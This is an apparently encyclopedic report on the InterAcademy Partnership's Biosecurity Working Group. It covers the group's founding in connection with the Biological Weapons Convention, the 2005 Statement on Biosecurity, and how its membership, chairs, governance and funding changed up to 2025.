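# The InterAcademy Partnership's Biosecurity Working Group: founding, member academies and structure

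## Why the working group was founded, and its first statement

The Biosecurity Working Group is a small expert body of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), the global network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine. IAP set it up in 2003 or 2004 (accounts differ) to give scientists a voice at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that outlaws biological weapons, and to promote responsible research. Biosecurity here means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety means preventing accidents. According to the US National Academies' *The 2nd International Forum on Biosecurity*, French, German, Russian and Chinese either have no word for biosecurity or use the same word for both.

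### Academies, the treaty and dual-use research

A national academy of sciences is a society of distinguished researchers elected for their scientific work. Many academies also advise their governments. In a paper for its tenth anniversary, IAP (2003) said that an academy can play a major role in its country only if it is scientifically excellent, independent of political and economic powers, and stable while governments come and go. IAP was then called the InterAcademy Panel on International Issues. It had about 90 members and a secretariat in Trieste, Italy, administered by the Third World Academy of Sciences. Much of its work consisted of statements, short texts that member academies endorse, and by the end of 2003 it had issued them on population, cities, sustainable development and human cloning. The National Academies recalled that neither IAP nor the two comparable world bodies, the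 International Council for Science and the InterAcademy Medical Panel, had previously dealt with security, beyond defending the openness of research and the human rights of scientists.

Countries that join the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and amounts that no peaceful purpose can justify. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons in war. Under the BWC, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a shell. The two activities can look much alike from outside, and the BWC has no inspectors to check which one a laboratory is doing.

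Research poses the same difficulty. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause harm. *International Roundtable on Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, a document from the US government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), acknowledges that arguably most life sciences research has some potential of this kind. A rule against all dual-use research would therefore prohibit most research in biology.

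### What pushed the academies into biosecurity

In January 1995 governments began negotiating a binding protocol to the BWC that would have allowed an international body to inspect suspect sites. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the approach, arguing that it would not strengthen confidence in compliance. The University of Bradford's *The First Intersessional Process of the BTWC 2003–2005* (2024) describes what the States Parties, as the treaty's members are known, did next. They suspended that autumn's five-yearly Review Conference for a year, and in November 2002 they settled for a programme of annual meetings on a fixed list of topics. The topic for 2005 was codes of conduct for scientists, which are written sets of duties, usually voluntary. Codes reached the agenda largely because the inspection talks had failed. Koos van der Bruggen (2009), in *Science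 of Mass Destruction*, links the choice to the States Parties' efforts to save the treaty from "a total crisis".

The anthrax letters came in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, and turned an existing worry about bioterrorism into the highest national security priority in the United States. The US government then spent heavily on defensive research, much of it the kind most likely to raise dual-use concerns. Van der Bruggen writes that life scientists were most shocked that the danger could come from within their own field. The FBI later suspected Bruce Ivins, a respected researcher at a US Army laboratory.

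In October 2003 the US National Academies released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after Gerald Fink of MIT, who chaired the study. Planning for the study began before the attacks, which made it much more visible. According to the National Academies' *Recognizing the Importance of Education*, the Fink committee held that biologists have "an affirmative moral duty" to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism. It accepted that scientists cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their findings, but said they can take reasonable steps, which the research community should work out. The committee relied mainly on self-governance by scientists, and in the report's summary the National Academies warned against applying the new American laws on dangerous pathogens too restrictively. The committee also argued that no country could do this alone,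 since the technologies were spreading across the world. That is a reason to involve an international body like IAP, and van der Bruggen says the Fink report inspired the working group.

The letters and the report explain why academies might have wanted such a group, but not why IAP formed one when it did. The main reason for the timing was the 2005 meeting. Jo Husbands and Katherine Bowman, in their chapter of Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues' *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), say that IAP created the group in large part to use the opportunity the meeting offered. Until then, as van der Bruggen observes, few life scientists had taken any part in public debate about biological weapons, and the initiative to involve them came from political and security circles.

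Not everyone accepted that the danger was great. The National Academies acknowledged that some critics thought terrorists had little need of new science because dangerous germs already existed in nature. Others saw an American habit of exaggerating terrorism, or pointed out that making a weapon takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from a journal article. Van der Bruggen himself thought an attack was very unlikely, though its effects could be immense, and that a code might suit such a risk better than stricter measures that hamper research.

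### 2003 or 2004?

IAP states on its project page that its General Assembly agreed to establish the working group in 2003. The other sources give 2004: Husbands and Bowman, van der Bruggen, the National Academies, and the working group's own website, which the Polish academy hosted.

The assembly met in Mexico City from 1 to 5 December 2003. IAP's *News in December 2003* (2003) reports the election of a new Executive Committee and a resolution on cloning, but nothing on biosecurity. The assembly also issued five statements, on science and the media, science education, the health of mothers and children, young academies and access to information. The paper that introduced them comes closest to biosecurity in a passing lament that weapons of mass destruction are "the hideous offspring of our technical virtuosity".

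According to a footnote by the National Academies, the assembly received a proposal in December 2003 from the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), an intergovernmental research centre based in Trieste, to write a code of conduct together. The footnote also records that the Executive Committee adopted a "Biosecurity Initiative" and formed a small working group in February 2004. The two dates can both be right if the assembly agreed in principle to take up the subject and left the committee to act on it. That is the most likely sequence, but the only evidence for the agreement in principle is IAP's own later account. 2004 is the better date for the start of the group as a working body.

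The membership supports this reading. The February group consisted of the academies of Italy, which led it, China, Cuba, Nigeria and the United States. All five had seats on the Executive Committee elected in Mexico City, with China's held by one of the two co-chairs, so the committee had evidently chosen the group from its own members.

### Six academies

Most accounts name a slightly different set of founders, with the British and Dutch academies alongside those of China, Cuba, Nigeria and the United States. These were the group's members by the end of 2004. Britain's Royal Society had joined in September, the Dutch academy had taken over the chair later in the year, and Italy's academy no longer appears in the lists. Calling these six the "founding academies" is therefore loose but harmless, since they saw the first statement through.

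Husbands and Bowman explain that most of the people pressing biosecurity as an issue had until then spoken for governments. The group's planners wanted support from organisations that scientists might listen to and trust, and they expected the range of member countries to give the group international credibility. The two writers do not explain further, but the rest of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The anthrax letters, the Fink report and the rejection of the protocol were all American, and a purely American appeal would have raised the suspicion that the United States was pressing its own fears on other countries. The Cuban and US academies both belonged to the group, although their countries had no diplomatic relations at the time. The academies of China, Cuba and Nigeria could speak to scientists who might have seen a Western initiative as an attempt to restrict their access to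 technology. The obvious gap was Russia, which is one of the BWC's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain, but had no academy in the group.

### The Statement on Biosecurity

In November 2004 IAP's Executive Committee accepted an American proposal to co-host an International Forum on Biosecurity, an idea that Rappert traces to the Fink report's call for international meetings. Just over 50 people from 20 countries attended the forum in Como, Italy, in March 2005. The sponsors had ruled out formal conclusions and recommendations, but participants in a session on codes of conduct discussed at length the IAP draft that the group had started with, and the group revised the text in response.

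The draft then went to Geneva, where the BWC's Meeting of Experts ran from 13 to 24 June. John Freeman, the British ambassador who chaired it, reported in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts* (2005) that 82 of the 155 States Parties attended, along with 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies. He had broken with custom by inviting outsiders as "guests of the meeting", because government experts would not necessarily have the knowledge that the subject required. Sergio Pastrana, foreign secretary of the Cuban Academy of Sciences, presented the draft. No official code competed with it, since the States Parties, as Freeman made clear, did not intend to negotiate or adopt one that year.

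The member academies endorsed the statement over the summer and autumn. The published text is dated 7 November 2005, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Endorsement—Biosecurity* (2005) announced its support the same month. IAP released the statement on 1 December, four days before the States Parties met again. Freeman mentioned it in his opening remarks and had it circulated to every delegation.

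The statement, as IAP (2005) published it, sets out five principles:

1. Awareness. Scientists have an obligation to do no harm. They should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and a good conscience does not excuse them from thinking about misuse by others. They should refuse research that has only harmful consequences.
2. Safety and security. Those who work with dangerous organisms or toxins should follow good, safe and secure laboratory procedures, whether these come from law or from common practice.
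3. Education and information. Scientists should know the laws and policies against the misuse of biology, and should teach them.
4. Accountability. Scientists who learn of activities that violate the BWC should raise their concerns with the appropriate people and authorities.
5. Oversight. Those who supervise research, or who judge projects and publications, should promote these principles among the people under them and act as role models.

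The demands are milder than they first appear. Almost no experiment has *only* harmful consequences, so the duty to refuse covers outright weapons work but leaves nearly all dual-use research to the scientist's judgement. Under the fourth principle, people should report violations, but it includes no protection for those who do. In its own text, ICGEB (2008) went further by placing the duty to avoid hostile uses of research above every other commitment, including military duties.

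Van der Bruggen reports that IAP first considered writing a code for its members, then settled on principles that each academy could "translate" into its own code. The National Academies and Husbands and Bowman both give the reason that people follow a code more readily if they, or bodies close to them, helped write it. Husbands and Bowman also distinguish codes of ethics, which set out ideals, from codes of conduct, which give guidance, and codes of practice, which an employer or regulator can enforce. A world body can set out ideals, but enforcement requires an institution with some power over the scientist.

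Time was also a factor. The UN had asked ICGEB for a finished code by June 2005, and by the autumn of 2004 it was clear that IAP could not draft a text and get its members' endorsement in time, so the two efforts went forward separately. ICGEB (2007) records that its board received the code in October 2005 and approved it in November 2006, almost a year after IAP had released its statement.

The United Nations' *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2005) records that the experts in Geneva disagreed about whether to have one universal code or many, and whether codes should come from the top down or the bottom up. UNESCO's consultations the following year produced perhaps the best argument for common rules, which is that they would help a scientist whose superiors press for work that ignores international standards. A code written by those superiors would be little use to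 that scientist. But Freeman's summary of the Geneva experts' suggestions, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005), was close to IAP's position. It proposed universal norms at the top, more detailed codes by scientific bodies in the middle and working rules for each institution at the bottom, and it advised governments to encourage scientists to write codes "rather than have them imposed on them".

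### Who endorsed it, and what they did next

Sources differ by one on how many academies endorsed the statement. The National Academies, van der Bruggen, and Husbands and Bowman say 69. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty, says 68 in *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008), as did the president of New Zealand's academy on the day of release, in Scoop's *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005). The list in IAP's published text (2005) has 68 names. Four more academies, those of Chile, Uzbekistan, the Vatican and the Caribbean, later asked to be added, so the 69th may be one of these, though none of the accounts identifies it. Sources also differ on IAP's total membership, giving either 93 or 94. On any of these figures, nearly three-quarters of the members signed.

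To find out what came of the statement, IAP sent its members a questionnaire in 2006 and again a year later. By January 2008, 21 of the 94 academies had answered the second questionnaire, including 11 that had not answered the first. Van der Bruggen concluded from the two surveys that most of the academies that replied had done no more than put the statement on their websites, and that only the Netherlands had developed a national code.

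The survey summary in his own appendix does not fully support this. It lists "code of conduct developed" for Zimbabwe and a national code in preparation for Senegal. Cuba reported a biosecurity standard in development, and Israel was preparing legislation. Perhaps van der Bruggen discounted Zimbabwe's code because it was not national in scope, or not about biosecurity; the entry is too short to tell. The Implementation Support Unit, which surveyed new codes in June 2008, described the Dutch code and listed none from Zimbabwe or Senegal. It is safest to conclude that the Netherlands had the only national biosecurity code known to be in print, and that Zimbabwe may have had another. One or two of the 73 academies that did not reply may also have had codes, but it is more likely that they had nothing to report.

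The Dutch code had an advantage over the others because its government wanted it. After the 2005 meetings, the education and science ministry asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences to write one. The academy brought in a focus group from science, industry and government. Most of its members knew about biosafety but had never considered deliberate misuse. They feared more bureaucracy, delays in shipping samples and limits on what they could publish. The academy assured them that the code was mainly meant to raise awareness and would not prescribe new rules.

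The Dutch code, published in the second half of 2007, is much more specific than IAP's principles. It covers funders, publishers and companies as well as researchers. It calls for checking research proposals for dual-use aspects, extra screening of staff and visitors where the work is sensitive, and checks on those who carry or receive dangerous materials. IAP calls on scientists to speak up, and the Dutch code also calls on institutions to make sure that whistleblowers do not suffer for it. Van der Bruggen did not expect any of this to stop a determined wrongdoer.

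By early 2008, perhaps three of the nearly 70 signatories had written a code or begun one, fewer than one would expect if national bodies were the right bodies to write codes. International unions of scientists moved faster. Mary Osborn, president of the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, left the June 2005 meeting convinced that her union needed a code, and a committee wrote one. The microbiologists' union approved its own in April 2006. This does not refute Husbands and Bowman's point that scientists will take a code more seriously if they helped to write it, because the surveys did not measure that.

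But the record suggests that a set of principles was not enough to get academies started. One reason, according to some respondents to the second survey, was that most African countries did not rank the threat highly because they had no part in making such weapons. These respondents asked for seminars, international coordination and collaboration with scientists in richer countries. The Dutch academy later gave this kind of help to its Indonesian counterpart, which had endorsed the statement in 2005 and went on to develop its own code of ethics.

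## Member academies and chairs since the founding

The Dutch academy wrote its national code while chairing the working group, but it had left the group by the end of 2011. Other founders left later, and the United States is the only one of the six founding countries that appears in every roster since.

| Date | Countries of the members | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | China, Cuba, Netherlands, Nigeria, United Kingdom, United States | Dutch academy |
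| December 2011 | China, Cuba, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Polish academy (Andrzej Górski) |
| 2014 | Australia, China, Cuba, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Poland, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Polish academy (Andrzej Górski) |
| 2020 | Argentina, Brazil, China, Egypt, Georgia, Germany, Ghana, Italy, Pakistan, Philippines, Russia, South Africa, Trinidad and Tobago, United Kingdom (two members), United States | Ann Arvin |
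| 2025 | Argentina, Côte d'Ivoire, Czech Republic, Germany, Iran, Ireland, Nigeria, North Macedonia, Pakistan, Peru, United States | Not named |

### From six academies to eleven

In 2011, Andrzej Górski, vice president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, addressed the BWC's Seventh Review Conference as the group's chair. His speech, the IAP Biosecurity Working Group's *Statement by The Biosecurity Working Group of the IAP* (2011), lists eight member academies. Five were founders, and those of Egypt, India and Poland had joined since the founding. The Dutch academy probably left when Poland took over the chair in 2010, or soon afterwards, but no account gives the date.

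The Dutch academy remained interested in the subject. In February 2013 it took part in a World Health Organization consultation on dual-use research, and the IAP Biosecurity Working Group counted it among the IAP participants. This does not mean it had rejoined the group, since Indonesia's academy was also counted and appears in none of the rosters.

In 2011 IAP gave the Polish academy a grant for a project on teaching scientists about dual-use research. One of the project's tasks, according to the IAP Biosecurity Working Group, was to invite more academies to join the group. The Australian academy probably joined first, in 2012, since an undated InterAcademy Partnership page about the project lists it but not the Russian academy. In December 2012 Górski told a meeting in Geneva that the Russian academy's entry considerably strengthened the group's international position. Russia had been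 the most obvious absence among the founders. Pakistan had joined by 2014, when the InterAcademy Partnership's *Working Group on Biosecurity* listed eleven academies.

### What individual academies contributed

Several academies contributed by hosting meetings. In September 2006 the Royal Society held a workshop with IAP and the International Council for Science on scientific developments relevant to the BWC. The Polish academy hosted one in Warsaw in November 2009 on teaching life scientists about dual-use research, with more than 60 participants from almost 30 countries. A year later the Chinese academy brought almost 80 people from 28 countries to Beijing to discuss trends in science and technology. The US National Academy of Sciences oversaw the international committees that wrote the reports on the Warsaw and Beijing meetings. The Warsaw workshop may help explain why Poland later became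 chair, since the Polish academy had just shown that it could run an international meeting on the subject.

The Polish academy was the most active member over the next few years, or at least the best documented, since it also ran the group's website. In December 2013 it held two events in Warsaw with the Military Institute of Hygiene and Epidemiology. One was a half-day workshop at which the institute's microbiologists, epidemiologists and public health experts worked through three case studies in risk assessment. The other was a seminar for doctors and people from law enforcement and national security. In May 2014 the academy and its partners held a conference in Poznan on the dual use of new technologies. Fifty of the 85 attendees were life-science students.

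This work brought the group close to the Polish state. The foreign ministry was patron of the Warsaw and Poznan events. In December 2012 the head of the military institute, Janusz Kocik, read the group's statement to the States Parties, and the Polish mission in Geneva hosted the group's planning meeting. The following August the Polish academy's Ryszard Słomski presented the group's position to the BWC's Meeting of Experts while also serving as a delegate of the Polish government. This help was useful to a small group with little money, but its planners had wanted a voice distinct from that of governments. A scientist listening to Kocik or Słomski might reasonably have wondered whether the speaker represented the group or the Polish government.

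Pakistan's academy concentrated on universities. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Activities in 2016*, the country's output of research articles rose from 511 in 2001 to more than 3,800 in 2011, and much of this was in the life sciences. In March 2015 Quaid-i-Azam University, with IAP's support, ran a workshop at the academy on dual-use education for policymakers and practitioners. A survey also examined how much Pakistani students learn about the subject. At a BWC meeting in August 2016, Zabta Shinwari described the academy's efforts to reach biotechnology students in remote parts of the country. Pakistan also contributed to the group's later work on codes of conduct. An IAP page traces the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for such codes, to early work by China and Pakistan.

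### Who held the chair, and until when

The Royal Irish Academy's *Call for Experts* (2020), which passed on an invitation from IAP, names Italy's Accademia dei Lincei, the Dutch academy and the Polish academy as the group's chairs in its first decade. Husbands and Bowman, in their chapter for Whitby and colleagues, name the Dutch academy as chair of the original six member academies, which did not include Italy's. Both accounts can be right because the Lincei's term fell in the first months of 2004, before those six were in place.

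Poland probably kept the title of chair until at least August 2016, although the sources conflict. According to the Royal Irish Academy, Poland stepped down in 2014 and the group then worked "on an ad hoc basis", in close partnership with the US National Academies. But IAP still named Poland as the lead academy in its list of activities for 2015, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP against bioweapons* (2016), a news item about the Geneva meeting at which Shinwari spoke, describes Poland as the chair. The 2015 entry repeats the wording of the 2014 report almost exactly, so somebody may have copied it without checking. The news item is better evidence because IAP wrote it in the week of the meeting, and Słomski, by then the group's coordinator, was there for the Polish academy. The Royal Irish Academy may have been dating the end of Poland's active leadership, or may simply have been wrong.

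Poland's role had shrunk by then. Górski, Kocik and Słomski had delivered most of the group's statements in Geneva between 2011 and 2014, but in August 2016 Peter McGrath, IAP's coordinator, read the statement. Of the eleven academies, only those of Poland, Pakistan and the United States had a representative there. Jo Husbands represented the US academy.

People from outside the membership also took part during the ad hoc years, well before IAP formally changed the membership. Serhiy Komisarenko spoke about the Ukrainian academy's work on scientific responsibility. Bert Rima, of Queen's University Belfast, presented a report on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which he had worked on for EASAC, the European regional network. Shinwari and Rima both became members in 2020.

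### Nominated experts replace the list of academies

In July 2020, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) asked its member academies to nominate experts for a new working group. It sought expertise in subjects such as bioethics, infectious diseases, pandemic research and biological risk management. The group IAP announced had 16 members and two ex-officio members. They came from 15 countries, and the American virologist Ann Arvin was chair.

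Rosters now listed individual experts, although under the terms of the call each expert would still represent an academy, a regional network or IAP itself. An academy could no longer keep its place just because it had always had one. It needed a candidate whom IAP would accept.

Five of the eleven countries on the 2014 list were no longer represented: Australia, Cuba, India, Nigeria and Poland. They included two founding countries, Cuba and Nigeria, and the country that had led the group for most of the previous decade. IAP gave no reason for the absences in its announcement. Those academies may have nominated nobody, or IAP may have preferred other candidates. China, Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States remained, and nine countries were new. Latin America and the Caribbean, previously represented only by Cuba, now had Argentina, Brazil, and Trinidad and Tobago.

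The new arrangement also gave a larger role to academies that do not represent a single country. The Global Young Academy's *Biosecurity workshop at GYA Annual General Meeting to unveil interactive video series* (2024) announced a project to promote the Tianjin guidelines. The Global Young Academy, an international academy of early- and mid-career scientists, ran the project within the working group with three other international academies, and IAP paid for it. The partners planned to present interactive videos and a social media toolkit in Washington in May 2024.

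### The group appointed in 2025

IAP called for nominations again in October 2024. Existing members could apply for another term, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *IAP Call for Nomination of Experts for Biosecurity and Urban Health* (2024), which gave the academy's institutes until 23 November to propose candidates. The 2020 group was still in place at the end of 2024; *Annual Report 2024* (McGrath, Kosti and Nitti, 2025) lists all 18 members, with Arvin as chair. IAP "reconstituted" the group in 2025, according to *Annual Report 2025* (McGrath, Kosti and Koelbl, 2026), which does not give the month.

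They list eleven members and one ex-officio member. IAP's project page gives affiliations in the same order, without the names. The introduction to that page still names the 15 countries of 2020, which is out of date. Put together, the two lists give this membership:

| Member | Country | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Couacy-Hymann | Côte d'Ivoire | Ivorian academy of sciences (ASCAD) |
| Modupeola Samaila | Nigeria | Academy of Medicine Specialities |
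| Wasim Sajjad | Pakistan | National University of Medical Sciences; Global Young Academy |
| Fatemeh Mohammadipanah | Iran | University of Tehran; Global Young Academy |
| Susana Goldstein Fink | Argentina | Institute of Experimental Medicine (IMEX); National Academy of Medicine |
| Melina Florez-Cuadros | Peru | Universidad Peruana Cayetano Heredia; Global Young Academy |
| Nancy Connell | United States | National Academy of Sciences |
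| Ljupčo Gjorgjinski | North Macedonia | UN Institute for Disarmament Research; DiploFoundation |
| Bert Rima | Ireland | Queen's University Belfast; Royal Irish Academy; EASAC |
| Thomas C. Mettenleiter | Germany | Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut; EASAC |
| Lucia Machová Urdzíková | Czech Republic | Institute of Experimental Medicine, Czech Academy of Sciences |
| Kavita Berger (ex officio) | United States | Observer |

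Of the 16 members appointed in 2020, only Goldstein Fink and Rima returned, along with Berger, who had been one of the two ex-officio members. The other ex-officio member, Katherine Bowman, who wrote the 2015 chapter with Husbands, did not return.

Three of the eleven members are affiliated with the Global Young Academy, which suits one of the group's stated aims, reaching young researchers. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Ljupčo Gjorgjinski*, Gjorgjinski is a fellow in science diplomacy and has served as a facilitator for the BWC, so he has diplomatic experience with the treaty.

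The group has also lost most of the large powers that once belonged to it. China, a member since 2004, and Russia, a member since 2012, are missing from the 2025 list, and McGrath and colleagues do not explain why. The United Kingdom is missing too, partly because IAP listed Rima under the United Kingdom in 2020 but under Ireland in 2025, although his university is in Belfast. The United States is now the only one of the BWC's three depositaries on the list. If Górski was right that Russia's entry strengthened the group's position, Russia's absence presumably weakens it, and China's should too. Nigeria has returned after its absence, through a medical academy.

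They do not identify the new chair either, but the post is not necessarily vacant. Their list for IAP's urban health group marks no chair, yet elsewhere in the same report they call Jo Ivey Boufford its chair. Couacy-Hymann's place at the top of the biosecurity list does not indicate who the chair is, because the names are grouped by continent, starting with Africa. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Nancy Connell* does not mention the chair among Connell's posts, and a biography from the National Academies calls her simply a member of the working group, although she might seem a likely successor to Arvin as the only full member from the United States. Connell is a microbial geneticist who has served on the US government's biosecurity advisory board and chairs a committee on dual-use research at Rutgers New Jersey Medical School.

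## Governance and funding within the InterAcademy Partnership

IAP appoints the working group's members and expects a report from the group's chair every year. IAP has changed considerably since it formed the group.

### How IAP is run

In 2016 the InterAcademy Panel, which had set up the working group, merged with two networks founded in 2000, the InterAcademy Medical Panel and the InterAcademy Council. For the next five years the three continued as divisions called IAP for Science, IAP for Health and IAP for Policy, each with its own governing committee. In South Korea in April 2019, the academies began discussing a simpler arrangement. A majority of academies endorsed new statutes in August 2021, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP members approve new statutes*, and a single Advisory Committee replaced the three committees.

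Under the InterAcademy Partnership's *Statutes v. III* (2021), the text sent to members for the vote, each academy has one vote in a General Assembly that meets every three years. The assembly approves candidates and advises on strategy, but a Board of six co-chairs makes the final decisions, though it must "give deference" to the assembly's votes. Three co-chairs come from high-income countries and three from low- and middle-income countries, with one co-president from each group. The Board also governs InterAcademy Partnership, Inc., a non-profit company in Washington whose bylaws override the statutes wherever the two conflict.

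Three other committees deal with policy advice, capacity building, and communication, education and outreach. Their main job is to help the co-chairs raise money, but each may also set up working groups. The biosecurity group is much older than this rule, and it is unclear which committee, if any, is responsible for it. McGrath and colleagues list biosecurity under science advice in their report for 2025, which suggests that the Policy Advice Committee is responsible. Under the terms IAP proposed in 2020, however, the group's chair reports directly to IAP's leadership.

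IAP scheduled its latest elections for July 2025, and the winners took office in December, at the end of the General Assembly in Cairo. The new Board consists of Margaret Hamburg (United States), Stephanie Burton (South Africa), Helena Bonciani Nader (Brazil), Marileen Dogterom (Netherlands), Gianfranco Pacchioni (Italy) and Carmencita Padilla (Philippines). Hamburg, Burton and Pacchioni had served on the previous Board. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP announces new Co-Presidents* reports that Hamburg remained co-president and Burton joined her.

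None of the working group's members sits on the new Board, the Advisory Committee or the other three committees, so nobody from the group takes part directly in these bodies' discussions of IAP's projects and budgets. The group's Ivorian member belonged to the Capacity Building Committee until December 2025.

The secretariat has offices in Trieste and Washington. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Governance* explains that The World Academy of Sciences hosts the Trieste office, which UNESCO staffs and administers. The US National Academy of Sciences hosts the Washington office.

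### Who pays for IAP

Member academies pay very little in cash. Under the statutes, the co-presidents may ask them for voluntary contributions, and academies normally cover their own costs of attending meetings. The accounts in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) show a total of $2,000 from member academies to the Trieste office for 2020 and 2021. The same report names 18 academies, out of about 150, that had given money or paid voluntary dues since 2013. Many others help in kind, by hosting meetings or lending staff.

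Most of the money comes from the Italian foreign ministry, which supplied about 91 per cent of the Trieste office's new income in 2025. The Washington office depends mainly on the US academies, whose contribution has fallen sharply.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian foreign ministry's contribution to Trieste | $802,438 | $746,879 |
| US academies' contribution to Washington | $292,177 | $49,327 |
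| Washington office's spending | $698,705 | $471,820 |
| Washington office's balance at the end of the year | $410,725 | $141,378 |

In 2025 the Washington office spent about eight times its income and covered the difference from its reserves. It could not do so for another year without new income. The shortfall matters to the working group because the US academies have been its closest partner since Poland's leadership role declined.

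The 2025 accounts do not list biosecurity separately. The Trieste office lists spending on young physicians ($73,297), the Global Young Academy ($15,000), climate change and health ($10,527) and science education ($6,588). The Washington office reports only a single total for projects, $168,954, and the project donors that McGrath and colleagues name paid for work on sexual harassment and urban health. These totals may include some money for biosecurity, but the group evidently has no standing budget.

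Staff time may be IAP's largest contribution. The Trieste office spent almost $495,000 on staff in 2025. IAP's coordinator, Peter McGrath, helped draft and edit the Tianjin guidelines, according to the Global Young Academy.

### The terms of reference of 2020

The call that the Royal Irish Academy passed on in July 2020 contains the fullest account of how the working group should operate. IAP gave the group three objectives: to promote responsible research, especially among young scientists; to advise international organisations and treaty bodies; and to involve more academies in both tasks. Members were also to build a wider network of academy experts who could carry information between international bodies and their own academies.

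In Bern in September 2018, IAP's leaders had agreed on a formula for the membership of such groups. It provides for 13 seats if each person fills only one. The Biosecurity Working Group had 16 full members in 2020 and 11 in 2025. The regional figures below count every full member, including those who also fit another row.

| Seats in the formula | Members in 2020 | Members in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
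| A chair from a willing academy | United States | Not named |
| Two experts from each of the four regional networks | Africa 3, Americas 4, Asia 3, Europe 4, Georgia 1, Russia 1 | Africa 2, Americas 3, Asia 2, Europe 4 |
| An expert for the medical academies | Probably Argentina | Argentina or Nigeria |
| One representative each of IAP Science and IAP Policy | None identified | None identified |
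| At least one young scientist | Probably Italy | Iran, Pakistan, Peru |

The match is approximate because neither IAP's *Meet new IAP Biosecurity Working Group (BWG)* nor its later lists show which seat each person filled. Italy's member in 2020, Felix Moronta, later coordinated the Global Young Academy's biosecurity project, so he probably held the young scientist's seat. Argentina's member has ties to a medical academy.

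Both groups had at least two members from every region. In 2025, however, IAP linked both Asian members to the Global Young Academy. If they held seats for young scientists, no one from Asia held the seats meant for its regional network.

The seats for IAP Science and IAP Policy lost their purpose when the 2021 statutes abolished the divisions' separate governing bodies. Without those two seats, the formula gives 11 seats, which matches the number of full members in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since the members' affiliations do not fit the formula's allocation of seats.

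IAP called these terms "proposed" and has apparently never published an adopted version, but it has followed them in part. As reported by the Czech Academy of Sciences, the October 2024 call repeated the three objectives almost word for word and invited nominations for the "next term of office", but did not include the seat formula. The objectives clearly still hold, but the formula may have become a rough guide.

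The rules on terms of office worked less well. Members were to serve three years and could stay for three more if they and their academies agreed and IAP's Steering Committee approved. IAP also wanted a way to replace some members after three years, so that the whole group would not leave together after six. Instead, the same people stayed about four years, and then all but two of the full members left at once.

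IAP planned for members to hold conference calls as often as the chair chose, and to meet in person only alongside other events, such as BWC meetings in Geneva, or when someone had found funding. Between January and March each year, the chair would give the leadership a summary, typically one or two pages long, which would also provide most of the biosecurity text for IAP's annual report.

Biosecurity had three pages in the InterAcademy Partnership's annual report in 2021 and a chapter of its own in both the *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and the report for 2024. In the report for 2025, it shares a short paragraph with urban health. According to McGrath and colleagues, the two groups spent the year identifying priorities, emerging risks and opportunities to collaborate. The 2025 coverage is much shorter than in earlier years, but a new group could hardly have done much more in its first months.

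### Where the working group's money comes from

In the 2020 call, IAP described its support as "small amounts of funding" that it had set aside or found elsewhere, and said that member academies had also raised money for particular events. It expected academies in rich countries to pay for their representatives to attend events, and promised only to seek some support for those from poorer countries. The Royal Irish Academy told applicants that they or their home institutions would have to pay. A scientist whose institution would not pay might therefore be unable to take part fully, even in a rich country.

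IAP also asked the new members to write a plan for the next three to five years and a full funding proposal, which IAP's leaders could help promote. If the members wrote the proposal, it had not led to a visible biosecurity budget by 2025.

The funding that IAP and its partners have disclosed was tied to projects. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Annual Report 2014* links Poland's leading role in this work to the grant its academy received in 2011. The IAP Working Group on Biosecurity described its activities as part of the project "granted to the Polish Academy of Sciences". For a few years, then, the group's programme was nearly the same as the project funded by the Polish grant. Host institutions also helped, and the co-organisers of the 2014 conference in Poznan included a local university and the agricultural office of the American embassy in Warsaw.

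The US State Department has been the most important outside funder. It supported the 2009 workshop in Warsaw, and in 2021 it paid for most of two projects, one on science advice for the BWC and the other on the Tianjin guidelines. The Federation of American Scientists and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security led these projects and invited IAP to take part, and members of the working group contributed to both.

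The InterAcademy Partnership says it awarded small grants to three projects in a 2023–2024 competition, including the Global Young Academy's project to promote the guidelines.

IAP has apparently not published the amounts of its own two grants or of the State Department's funding. It set aside $175,000 for competitive grants on all subjects for 2024 and 2025 together, so the biosecurity project is unlikely to have received more than tens of thousands of dollars.

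This arrangement lets IAP bring in experts from many countries without paying salaries or maintaining another office, so it did not need a large grant before appointing 16 people in 2020. But little happens unless an academy volunteers to lead or somebody pays for a project. The clearest evidence is that after Poland's leadership faded, IAP took until 2020 to restore the group's formal status.

Relying on project money also gives funders some influence over what the group works on. In 2021 its members joined projects led by American organisations instead of starting with a plan of their own. This probably had a modest effect on the agenda, because IAP had been interested in codes of conduct since 2004 and in scientific developments relevant to the BWC since at least 2006. Still, with a small budget of its own, the group could have chosen its subjects more freely.

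### The American role and the group's independence

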